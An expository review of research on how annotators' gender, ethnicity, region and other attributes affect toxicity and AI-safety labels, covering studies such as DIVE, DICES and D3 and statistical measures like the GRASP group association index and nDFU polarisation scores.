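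Some of the one-point gaps must be chance, because an average of five annotations is unstable. Two control pools would also have differed on some comments, but the study had no second control pool to show how many. The individual comments are more persuasive, although Goyal and colleagues picked them from the hundred or so with the largest gaps. One sarcastic comment suggested that a White man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill instead of a terrorist. All five control annotators called it toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. Another comment pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was Black and the victims were White. All the African American annotators called that one toxic, and none of the control annotators did.

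The LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool in much the same way. Four of the five control annotators marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. All the LGBTQ annotators objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, but no one in the control pool did. The control annotators may have reacted to the word "gay" in the first comment and missed a calmly worded insult in the second.

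A dataset labelled by annotators from the general population would mostly record the control pool's view. Goyal and colleagues put African Americans at 13.4 per cent of the US population and LGBTQ people at 4.5 per cent. If five annotators were drawn at random in those proportions, African Americans would be a majority on about 2 per cent of comments and LGBTQ people on fewer than one in a thousand. From these communities' point of view, the labels would then be wrong in two opposite ways, flagging some comments that defend them and passing some that attack them. Lowering the threshold for toxicity would fix the second error but make the first one worse.

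### Generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the comparison to images. Their DIVE dataset contains 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. They recruited 637 annotators living in the United States or the United Kingdom, with similar numbers in each of 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. For each pair, annotators from at least 20 of these combinations rated how harmful they personally found it, from 0 to 4, and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

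Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, partly because of how Rastogi and colleagues chose the images. They took them from an earlier collection in which five annotators trained in safety policy had judged each image, and gave priority to those on which the verdicts were most evenly split.

Black annotators gave an average personal harm rating of 1.20, compared with 1.04 for South Asian, 0.91 for East Asian, 0.90 for Latino and 0.77 for White annotators. A randomly chosen Black annotator has a 0.57 probability of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen White annotator, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The three age groups had almost identical averages of 0.96 or 0.97.

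Rastogi and colleagues simulated small safety reviews to see whether such gaps would change a verdict. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then checked whether only one of the two averages crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs for which this happened in at least half the runs. Of the 450 pairs in the bias and stereotype category, South Asian, Latino and Black annotators each flagged between 24 and 28 that other annotators would not have flagged. White annotators would not have flagged 17 that the others did. Although the material was chosen for being contentious, a group's verdict reliably differed from everyone else's on only about one in twenty pairs in this category.

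The simulation alone cannot distinguish strictness from item-specific differences, because a group that rates every pair slightly higher will also push some pairs over the threshold. For gender, strictness seems a good explanation, since women flagged nearly everything that men flagged and 9 to 14 more pairs in each category. For ethnicity, there is evidence of something else in the rank correlations that Rastogi and colleagues also calculated. These depend only on the order in which annotators place the pairs, so uniform strictness does not affect them. Black annotators' rankings correlated less with most other groups' rankings. Erratic ratings could have the same effect, but Black annotators agreed with one another about as well as members of other groups did among themselves.

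Each ethnic group makes up about a fifth of the annotators in DIVE, so a majority label would under-represent Black annotators' higher ratings even though the pool is balanced. The label would be even closer to the White annotators' view in a pool like Kumar and colleagues', where 71 per cent of annotators belonged to no racial or ethnic minority.

By majority vote, the trained annotators judged 24 per cent of the pairs unsafe and often did not flag biased images that the DIVE annotators considered harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained annotators, because all five had agreed with the submitter that 2,308 of the roughly 5,200 pairs in the original collection were unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues kept only 55 of these.

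### Where men and women agree

Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for gender differences in how annotators labeled four language datasets and found almost none (*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, 2022).

- **Emotion:** Three men and three women rated 1,000 news headlines for six emotions, and for how positive or negative they were.
- **Word similarity:** 196 men and 157 women rated how similar and how closely related the words in 498 pairs were.
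- **Sentiment:** 736 men and 744 women rated the texts in the sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues had used, many of them about age.
- **Inference:** 282 men and 211 women read 1,200 short texts and judged whether the writer believed a given statement.

Biester and colleagues ran two tests, which correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of difference. The first tested whether men and women used the rating scale differently. The researchers shuffled the annotators into random groups up to 10,000 times and counted how often the random groups differed more than the actual groups of men and women. The second test measured agreement on individual items. It compared how much each annotator agreed with the combined judgement of other people of the same gender and how much they agreed with that of the other gender.

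The first test showed a difference only in the sentiment task, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women. The second showed no significant difference in any task. These results suggest that a majority label for the four datasets would not noticeably under-represent either gender.

The null result for word similarity is much stronger than the one for emotion. The six people in the emotion data can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme division would occur by chance one time in ten. That makes the data very weak evidence about men and women in general. Hundreds of people took part in the word-similarity study, and the dataset's creators had chosen some of the pairs because men or women commonly associate those words, which should have made a gender difference easier to find.

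On tasks about offence and harm, findings differ on whether women or men rate content as more offensive or harmful. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did.

| Source | What annotators judged | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| *Like trainer, like bot?* | Toxicity of comments | Slightly lower (by 0.043) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of social media comments | No significant difference (odds ratio 0.95) |
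| Sap and colleagues | Anti-Black posts | More offensive (by 0.32 standard deviations) and more racist (by 0.34) |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Personal harm from generated images | Higher (1.08 against 0.85) |
| Biester and colleagues | Emotion, word similarity, sentiment, inference | No significant difference in agreement |

A developer who knew only that women had been stricter in DIVE would therefore predict the wrong direction for the 2017 comments. The difference of 0.043 is statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.048, but it is too small to change many labels.

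Null results like those of Biester and colleagues may also be published less often than they should be. When they asked the creators of 23 datasets for annotators' backgrounds, 16 replied, and most had never collected that information. Researchers are more likely to record gender or race when they already expect it to matter, as in work on hate speech.

### Do groups differ most over content about themselves?

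A natural explanation for these findings is that groups disagree only when the content concerns them. Xu and Jurgens come close to this view in their survey, concluding that the effects of identity depend on the task and are less consistent when the task is less socially sensitive. The explanation fits well with the comments on which the pools recruited by Goyal and colleagues disagreed, the biased images in DIVE, and the absence of gender differences in judging whether two words are similar.

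Goyal and colleagues' statistics support it less well than their examples do. Of the comments that the African American and control pools rated at least a point apart on average, 71 per cent mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50 per cent of those where the two averages were equal. The figures for the LGBTQ pool are nearly the same. But Goyal and colleagues had selected two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, so 71 per cent is not far above what a random draw would give. The comments with equal averages differ more from the dataset as a whole, and many of them may have been harmless to any reader. The odds ratios don't settle the matter either, because they don't distinguish between comments about African Americans, comments about LGBTQ people and comments about neither.

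Other results contradict the explanation. In the study by Sap and colleagues, the gap between women and men on the anti-Black posts was as large as the gap between Black and White annotators, even though the posts were about race. Women in DIVE rated more of the violent images as unsafe than men did, as well as more of the sexual ones. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, very religious people and parents were among the strictest annotators, although the comments came from general social media and were not chosen to be about religion or children.

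Members of a group can disagree even about content that concerns the group. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) describes a post that presented abortion, contraception and feminism as parts of a plot to reduce the population. Of the three women who judged it, two, both White, found it inoffensive and the third, who was Hispanic, found it offensive, and the aggregated label became "inoffensive". One post cannot show that ethnicity made the difference.

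A better explanation is probably that groups differ when a judgement depends on a value or experience that is more common in some groups than in others. This would explain disagreement over content about the group itself, since people who have been targets of abuse know its forms. It would also explain the religious annotators' strictness, the conservatives' dislike of swearing, and the finding that attitudes predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did. The explanation applies to countries too. Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that people in eight countries differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but that people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful.

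On some tasks, groups may disagree because they perceive the material differently, even if they hold the same values. *MOS-Bias* (2026), which concerns ratings of speech quality, cites evidence that men and women differ in how they perceive sound, which could lead them to rate the same recording differently.

How much groups disagree depends on the wording of the question as well as the content. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic backgrounds mark the arguments in the same documents under four different sets of guidelines, and found that the bias depended on how the guidelines defined the task. DIVE shows the same effect with a single change of wording. When annotators rated how harmful an image was to them personally, Black annotators' average was 0.43 points above White annotators',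 and the gap between women and men was 0.23. When the same annotators rated how harmful other people would find the same images, both gaps shrank by more than half, to 0.20 and 0.09.

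## How is agreement inside a group compared with agreement across groups?

Comparing groups' average ratings can miss differences over particular items. Another approach checks whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a framework called *GRASP* (Group Associations in Perspectives). It scores each group, then each attribute (such as gender or age), and tests whether the scores could be due to chance.

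### From two agreement scores to one ratio

The framework needs two scores for every group. The first is in-group agreement, which Prabhakaran and colleagues measure with Krippendorff's alpha, using only the annotations of the group's members.

The second is cross-group agreement, for which they use cross-replication reliability (XRR). Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, designed this score to compare two separate pools of annotators who had judged the same items. It has the same form as alpha:

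XRR = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Each pair here contains one annotation from each group. The observed disagreement, dₒ, is the share of pairs that differ when both annotations are of the same item. The expected disagreement, dₑ, is the share that differ when the annotations can be of any items. The score has the same interpretation as alpha. In GRASP, the second group is always everyone else in the annotator pool.

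Dividing one score by the other gives the group association index:

GAI = in-group alpha / XRR

A GAI of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as they agree with one another. Above 1, they agree more with one another, and below 1, they agree more with outsiders. In-group agreement alone would not show this difference, because it is high for every group when a task is easy.

### A worked example

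Suppose that six annotators mark four comments as offensive (1) or not offensive (0).

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators in group A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three annotators in group B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members of group A never differ, so their alpha is 1. Each of the nine pairs of one member of A and one member of B differs on comment 2 and agrees on the other three, so the observed disagreement is dₒ = 1/4 = 0.25.

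Half of group A's annotations and a quarter of group B's are 1s. If we draw one annotation at random from each group, the probability that A's is 1 and B's is 0 is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the probability of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. These sum to dₑ = 0.5. XRR is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and group A's GAI is 1/0.5 = 2.

Group B also scores 2, because its members agree perfectly too and XRR is the same in both directions. The index thus shows that members of each group agree more with one another than with the other group, but not whose view the labels follow. If two more people joined the pool, the majority label for comment 2 would be "not offensive" if they shared B's views and "offensive" if they shared A's, but both groups would still have a GAI of 2.

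### Testing the score against shuffled groups

Any random group of people will score a little above or below 1, so Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test, like the one Biester and colleagues used to compare men and women. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators and keep each person's answers the same. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a more extreme score than the real one.

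Standard tests assume independent observations, but annotations are not independent, because one person supplies many of them and many people judge the same item. Randomly reassigning people to groups, along with all their annotations, preserves these dependencies. It also compares each group with random groups of the same size, so a small group needs a more extreme score to count as significant.

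In the six-person example, one shuffle in ten gives a GAI of 2, and the rest give 0.93 or 0.97. Even this perfect split would therefore not be significant. Six annotators were too few for the same reason in the emotion data that Biester and colleagues studied.

Testing many groups creates another problem, because some will pass by luck. Prabhakaran and colleagues report which results pass at the 5 per cent level without correction and which still pass after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With 20 tests, the limit is 0.05/20 for the smallest, 2 × 0.05/20 for the next, and so on. The procedure accepts the result with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted results should be false alarms.

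The uncorrected results call for more caution than a 5 per cent threshold normally would. Under the published formula, the test counts the shuffled scores above the real score if the real score is in the upper half of the shuffled scores, and those below it otherwise. A group with nothing unusual about it can therefore reach 0.05 at either end, so about 10 per cent of such groups would pass.

The permutation test is also slow. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which develops a polarisation measure, tried one and dropped it because it took too much computation.

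### The two datasets

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the framework to DICES-350, the part of DICES whose annotators are all in the United States, and to D3, a dataset from 21 countries.

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 annotators judge all of them. They then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104. For each conversation, annotators answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60 per cent of the verdicts were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

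D3, also called D3CODE, has many more annotators but far fewer annotations per item. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in eight world regions to rate 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Half the comments were likely to divide people, and another 40 per cent mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion. Each annotator judged about 35 comments, plus five obviously harmless ones as checks, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed even one check. For the GRASP analysis, a rating of 3 or more counted as "offensive".

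The comments were in English and all the annotators reported a high level of English, so the regional samples probably differ less than the regions' populations do. Davani and colleagues also measured annotators' moral values.

### Which groups stood apart

In DICES-350, no age group or gender had a significant GAI, and Latine annotators were the only racial or ethnic group that did. More groups had significant scores when Prabhakaran and colleagues combined race and gender. All six scores in the table are significant before correction, but only one remains significant after it.

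| Group in DICES-350 | Annotators | In-group alpha | XRR | GAI | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
| Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |

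These are early results on intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes together. White annotators as a whole score 0.908, which is not significant, but white men score 1.262 and white women 0.752. A developer who compared only races or only genders would have missed both of these scores.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, had already found something similar among 252 annotators from the United States and India, including the DICES-350 annotators. They used a multilevel model, a regression that gives each annotator and each conversation its own baseline. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to see a problem with a conversation, and East Asian women were less likely.

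D3 produced more significant results, including these:

| Group in D3 | Annotators | In-group alpha | XRR | GAI | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinosphere, 50 and over | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.225 | Yes |
| Gender "Other" | 41 | 0.209 | 0.096 | 2.172 | Table: no; text: yes |
| Western Europe, 18 to 30 | 259 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.402 | Yes |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 | Yes |
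| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 | Yes |
| Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 | Yes |
| Sinosphere, 30 to 50 | 228 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.405 | Yes |

The Sinosphere here means China and culturally related countries. The gender category "Other" covers annotators who did not identify as men or women. *GRASP* reports this category's score inconsistently, as significant only before correction in its tables but as still significant after correction in its text. The tables' more cautious reading seems better, since neither the group's alpha nor its XRR is significant on its own.

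The evidence that groups differ at all is stronger in D3 than in DICES-350. Of the 54 groups tested in D3, 23 pass the uncorrected test, whereas chance alone would produce about five even at a 10 per cent rate. In DICES-350, six of 20 pass, whereas chance would produce about two. These counts are only a rough guide because the groups overlap. White men, for example, are also in the White group.

The comments that divided the regions in D3 are harder to identify. Davani and colleagues list one that blamed feminism for transgender athletes. By majority vote, annotators in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian regions found it offensive, and those in the other four did not. But each region supplied only about four annotations per comment, so one person could reverse a region's verdict. Comments that mentioned social groups divided the regions most, with an average standard deviation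 of 0.47 between the regions' majority verdicts. The standard deviation of eight coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, would average about 0.46, so this figure cannot show that the regions held different views about those comments.

### Choosing which attributes to recruit for

A developer who wants a varied pool has to decide which attributes matter. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose the diversity sensitivity index (DSI), the highest GAI of any group within an attribute. In DICES-350 it is 1.052 for age, 1.071 for gender, 1.139 for race and 1.262 for race and gender combined. They conclude that recruiting for this task should prioritize variety in race and gender, and that age may matter less.

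The conclusion about age rests on uncertain data. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 members of Gen Z among the 104 annotators, while *GRASP* lists 34.

Taking the highest score also favours attributes that divide the pool into many small groups, because small groups have more erratic scores and each one is another chance of a high value. In D3, region and age together make 24 groups and gender makes three, so region and age would tend to have a higher DSI even if neither they nor gender mattered. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the DSI as significant whenever the corresponding GAI is significant, but that test doesn't account for choosing the highest of several GAIs. A fairer test would shuffle the profiles many times and compare the DSI with the highest GAI from each shuffle. The DSI also leaves out low scores, so Asian women's 0.540 has no effect on it.

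### Standing apart or just being consistent

A GAI above 1 suggests that a group has a view of its own, but a group can also score above 1 because its members answer more consistently than other people. This follows from an approximation by Wong and colleagues:

XRR ≈ ρ × √(alpha of group 1 × alpha of group 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two groups' average ratings of the items, after allowing for noise. Dividing group 1's alpha by this expression gives:

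GAI of group 1 ≈ √(alpha of group 1 / alpha of group 2) / ρ

Suppose two groups have exactly the same views on average, so ρ is 1, but one has an alpha of 0.25 and the other 0.16. The first group's GAI is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the second's is 0.8, although the groups differ only in consistency.

The men and women in DICES-350 fit this pattern. Alpha is 0.187 for men and 0.160 for women, so if the two groups had identical views, XRR should be about √(0.187 × 0.160) = 0.173, and it is 0.175. The GAI values, 1.071 for men and 0.916 for women, therefore seem to reflect how consistently each group answered. Neither value is statistically significant.

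Consistency may explain the score of Latine annotators as well. They agreed unusually well both with one another and with everyone else. *GRASP* does not list the alpha of all non-Latine annotators, but if it was about 0.17, roughly midway between the figures for men and women, consistency alone would give a GAI of 1.12, close to the actual 1.139. The same method gives 1.13 for White men, which leaves part of their actual 1.262 unexplained. The evidence that a group judged the conversations differently is therefore stronger for White men than for Latine annotators.

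In the study of generated images by Rastogi and colleagues, Black annotators had a GAI of 1.12, which remained significant after correction. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which appears to analyse the same annotations, gives the two parts of the ratio. Black annotators' alpha was 0.257, close to the 0.268 for White annotators and 0.258 for South Asian annotators, but their XRR of 0.230 was significantly low. Their GAI was above 1 because they agreed less with people outside their group. Latine annotators in DICES-350 had almost the same GAI but agreed more with people outside their group, so the GAI alone does not distinguish the two cases.

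The groups that stand out also differ between images and conversations. White women scored 1.14 on the images and 0.752 on the conversations, although neither result is significant after correction. Among Black annotators, the high score on images came mainly from younger people. Gen Z scored 1.39 and Millennials 1.30, both significant after correction, while Gen X scored only 1.06.

Wong and colleagues remove the effect of consistency within each group by dividing XRR by √(alpha of group 1 × alpha of group 2). They tested this on judgements of facial expressions from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, the XRR between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, mostly because awe is hard to recognise rather than because of a cultural difference. Annotators within each city barely agreed about awe either, with alpha-like scores of about 0.12, and the corrected figure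 is 0.69.

### Small denominators and small groups

Older annotators in the Sinosphere have the highest GAI in either dataset, 2.225. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the group as having high in-group cohesion, but its alpha is only 0.137, which is not significantly higher than in random groups of the same size. The GAI is high because the XRR is even lower than the alpha, at 0.061. The GAI would have been 1.69 if the XRR had been 0.02 higher, and 3.34 if it had been 0.02 lower.

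The low XRR remained significant after correction, so these annotators probably judged the comments differently from everyone else. But two members of the group would often disagree with each other, even though the GAI makes the group look as if it shares a view. The difference between alpha and XRR is less striking than their ratio. Alpha is 0.076 higher than XRR for this group, compared with 0.5 higher in the worked example, where the GAI is slightly lower. Reporting alpha and XRR alongside the GAI would prevent the confusion.

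GAI stops making sense when XRR is zero or negative. Annotators in Mexico City agreed fairly well with each other about which faces showed contentment (0.449), as did those in Kuala Lumpur (0.636), but the XRR between the two cities was −0.034. The two groups were clearly divided, yet Mexico City's GAI would be −13, and a value below 1 nominally means that annotators agreed better with outsiders than with each other.

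Small groups make the scores less stable. The nine White men in DICES-350 form only 36 pairs, and each man is in eight of them. The lowest GAI in that dataset, 0.312, is for a group of four multiracial women and is not significant.

Groups in D3 are effectively smaller than they look, because most pairs of annotators never judged the same comments. The comments were split into about 130 batches of about 35 each. If the 104 older annotators from the Sinosphere were spread over these batches at random, only about 30 to 40 pairs of them shared a batch, and the group's alpha depends entirely on those pairs. The 41 people in the gender category "Other" would form only about six such pairs, so their score of 2.172 is very weak evidence about non-binary annotators in general.

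In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied GRASP to political groups and found that such scores can be unstable. Their two datasets were comments on American news channels' YouTube videos and 5,000 comments from the collection by Kumar and colleagues.

| Group | GAI, YouTube comments | GAI, other social media comments |
|---|---|---|
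| Democratic men | 1.152 | 0.635 |
| Republican men | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| Republican women | 1.434 | 1.199 |
| Independent men | 1.103 | 1.506 |

Some of these changes could be due to the different comments. But Pandita and colleagues then removed 17 annotators with very low quality scores from the second dataset, and the GAI of Republican men rose from 0.703 to 1.361. Republican men now seemed to have a distinctive common view instead of none, although the comments were the same. In the YouTube data, a similar clean-up made seven significant results disappear and seven new ones appear, about as many as false positives alone would produce. Pandita and colleagues therefore advise against reading these p-values as a strict measure of significance.

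### What a score below 1 can hide

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a group with a GAI below 1 may contain subgroups that agree more with outsiders than with each other.

Suppose everyone outside a group marks four comments 1, 1, 0, 0. Two of the group's four members are stricter and both answer 1, 1, 1, 0, while the other two are more permissive and both answer 1, 0, 0, 0. Although the members of each half agree with one another perfectly, the group's alpha is only 0.375. Its XRR is 0.5, so its GAI is 0.75, almost the same as White women's in DICES-350.

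The Sinosphere shows this on a larger scale. Annotators aged 50 and over have a GAI of 2.225 and those aged 30 to 50 have a GAI of 0.405, although the region's overall GAI of 1.002 suggests nothing distinctive.

The low agreement among the nine Asian women in DICES-350 (0.540) may have a similar cause. *GRASP* uses a single "Asian" category, but Homan and colleagues found that South Asian and East Asian women differed from White annotators in opposite directions. If the nine women came from both backgrounds, combining two groups with different views could have lowered their agreement, though nine people are too few to check this.

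Random answers can produce the same score. Suppose a group's members share everyone else's views but answer at random half the time. A member and an outsider both give their actual views on about half the items, so XRR falls by half. Two members both do so on only about a quarter, so alpha falls to a quarter of its usual value and the GAI is 0.5. The index therefore cannot distinguish a group with two opposing views from an inattentive group with one common view.

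### How the choice of measure changes the picture

GRASP can also use measures other than alpha and XRR, and Prabhakaran and colleagues report some of these. One is plurality size, the share of a group's members who chose the group's most popular answer to an item. Another is negentropy, which is higher when a group's answers to an item are concentrated on one option instead of spread evenly. Neither measure corrects for how common each answer is overall.

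The choice of measure matters most for White annotators in DICES-350, who agreed with each other rather poorly by one measure and unusually well by two others. Their alpha (0.145) is lower than expected for random groups, though not significantly. Their plurality size (0.744) and negentropy (0.498) are both significantly higher than expected before correction.

This is probably because they chose "safe" so often, especially the men, who chose it nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Matches on such a common answer raise plurality size but add little to alpha. Plurality size reflects the group's tendency to give the same verdict, while alpha depends on whether its members single out the same conversations as unsafe.

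Voting agreement is the most direct of these measures for judging whose views a dataset holds. Prabhakaran and colleagues take the most popular answer within a group for each item, do the same for everyone else, and calculate alpha between the two sets of answers. This compares the labels that the two groups would have produced if each had annotated the dataset alone. Alpha is 0.796 for Black annotators and 0.747 for Latine annotators, who had the highest GAI of any racial group. For White annotators it is 0.552, a low result that holds after correction. A pool made up only of White annotators would therefore have produced noticeably different labels, a difference that their GAI of 0.908 does not reveal.

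An average over 350 conversations can also hide a sharp split over one of them. Black annotators' GAI of 1.063 was not significant. But Homan and colleagues describe one conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White annotators.

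## How can a split between groups be told from ordinary scatter?

When annotators disagree over an item, their answers may be scattered across the scale or grouped in separate clusters. Separate clusters suggest competing views, but agreement scores often fail to distinguish them from scatter. Researchers call this clustering polarisation, and have developed measures to detect it and to check whether the clusters match groups of annotators. However, many language datasets have only three to five annotators per item, so a single stray answer can look like a cluster.

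### Two comments with the same amount of disagreement

Suppose 30 annotators rate two comments for toxicity from 1 to 5.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Comment B | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Both comments have an average rating of 3 and the same average squared difference between two annotators (about 4.1). Krippendorff's alpha therefore counts equal disagreement on both if it treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers. But the annotators of comment B form two camps, centred on 2 and 4, and nobody rated it 3.

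The last column shows the normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU), a measure proposed by Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*. It starts at the most common rating and moves outwards in both directions. If the answers have a single peak, the shares never rise along the way. Any rise is a sign of a second peak:

nDFU = largest rise from one rating to the next / share of the most common rating

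If ratings from 1 to 5 have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the most common rating is 1. From there the share falls by 0.3, stays level twice and then rises by 0.2, so nDFU is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Rearranging the same shares as 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 gives an nDFU of 0, although two annotators are as likely to choose the same rating as before. Pavlopoulos and Likas remark in passing that an even spread of ratings scores 1, but their formula gives 0. The *Module Documentation* for apunim, a software library that calculates nDFU, confirms that the score is 0.

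The nDFU measure matches expert opinion fairly well. Sixty researchers who study polarisation had judged how polarised 15 charts of opinions looked, and Pavlopoulos and Likas found a correlation of 0.90 between nDFU and the average judgement.

However, nDFU does not measure how far apart the camps are, so camps at 1 and 3 can score as high as camps at 1 and 5. A gradual rise to a second peak also scores lower than a sudden one, so shares of 0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give only 0.25. With two possible answers, nDFU is always 0 because there is no room for a dip between them. If annotators can also answer "unsure" but rarely do, almost any split between yes and no counts as polarisation.

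### One stray answer can look like a camp

Suppose five annotators rate a comment 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so nDFU is again 0.5. But the second peak comes from one person, who may have misread the comment.

If five annotators chose their ratings at random, nDFU would be above 0 on 65 per cent of comments and at least 0.5 on half of them. With very many annotators rating at random, it would be close to 0. A high nDFU from five annotators is therefore weak evidence of two camps.

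Pavlopoulos and Likas are more optimistic and conclude that nDFU can detect polarisation from ten or fewer annotations. They base this on a test in which they reduced the number of experts judging the 15 charts and still found a high correlation. Because the charts stayed the same, the test shows that a few experts are enough to judge a chart, not that a few annotators are enough to produce a reliable one.

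### Does the split disappear inside every group?

Even a reliable nDFU does not show which annotators are on each side. Pavlopoulos and Likas therefore proposed a second test, in which an attribute such as gender explains an item's polarisation if nDFU is above 0 for all annotators together but exactly 0 within each group defined by that attribute. One item that passes is the comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, which split the LGBTQ and control pools recruited by Goyal and colleagues.

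Requiring a score of exactly 0 is very strict. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), simulated a comment on which men and women mostly disagreed with each other. nDFU was 0.62 for everyone, 0.10 for women and 0.37 for men. Gender clearly accounts for much of this split, but the test would not attribute any of it to gender, because neither group scores exactly 0.

With few annotators, the test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose three people rate a comment 1 and two rate it 5. An unrelated attribute that divides these five people into a group of three and a group of two will match the split in ratings by chance one time in ten. A developer who checked thousands of comments this way would find many apparent group splits and couldn't tell from the test which ones were due to chance.

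### Splits that no grouping removes

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also asked whether group membership could ever explain all polarisation. They used the comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, the posts collected by Sap and colleagues, and both parts of DICES (DICES-350 and DICES-990). The first two datasets have about five annotators per item, and DICES has around 70 or more.

For each item, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for the group of at least three annotators with the lowest nDFU. They searched every possible group, or a large random sample when there were too many, so the search included groups defined by things nobody had recorded, such as whether people had eaten lunch. If even the lowest nDFU is above 0, no grouping of the available annotators removes the split. They call the remaining split "inherent polarization" and report that it is common in the Kumar and Sap datasets, where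 it sometimes reaches 1, and absent from DICES.

The DICES result was inevitable. Annotators could answer yes, no or unsure, so at least 24 of the 70 must have given the same answer. Those 24 form a group with an nDFU of 0, whatever the conversation was about.

The result for the other two datasets is hard to reconcile with the published formula. The lowest nDFU is 0 whenever three annotators choose the same rating or adjacent ratings. Five annotators on a five-point scale can avoid this only if they use just the ratings 1, 3 and 5, with no more than two people on each, and even then the lowest nDFU is 0.5. The formula should therefore find few such comments, and none with five annotators should reach 1.

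The calculation may instead have divided all the annotators of a comment into groups of at least three, as the paper describes for DICES. Five annotators cannot form two such groups, so every split would remain unexplained. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the splits may be explained by a group that has no members among the annotators. This is possible, but having too few annotators would produce the same result even if every relevant group were present.

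### Opposite splits that cancel

If groups disagree in different directions on different items, combining the answers to many items hides the disagreement, so it may not make up for having few annotators on each item.

Suppose men rate one comment 1 and women rate it 5, and the ratings are reversed on a second comment. On each comment, gender explains the split perfectly. If we pool the two comments, half of the men's ratings are 1 and half are 5, and so are half of the women's. nDFU is then 1 for men, for women and for everyone together, so gender appears to explain nothing.

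Two groups can differ in opposite directions on different items, so their differences cancel out when the items are pooled. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show this with simulated data, but it also happens with real annotators. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the African American and control pools differed in both directions about equally often. A developer should therefore calculate polarisation separately for each item and then average the results.

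### A score for each group, with an unclear sign

The measure that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos propose, called apunim (short for "a posteriori unimodality"), works this way. It leaves out items on which annotators are not polarised and compares each group with random groups of the same size:

apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

P_group is the average nDFU within the group, and P_random is the average within the random groups. As in GRASP, the random groups are matched in size to the real group to account for the erratic scores of small groups. The earlier unimodality test does not account for this. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then use a t-test to check whether the group's score differs from those of the random groups.

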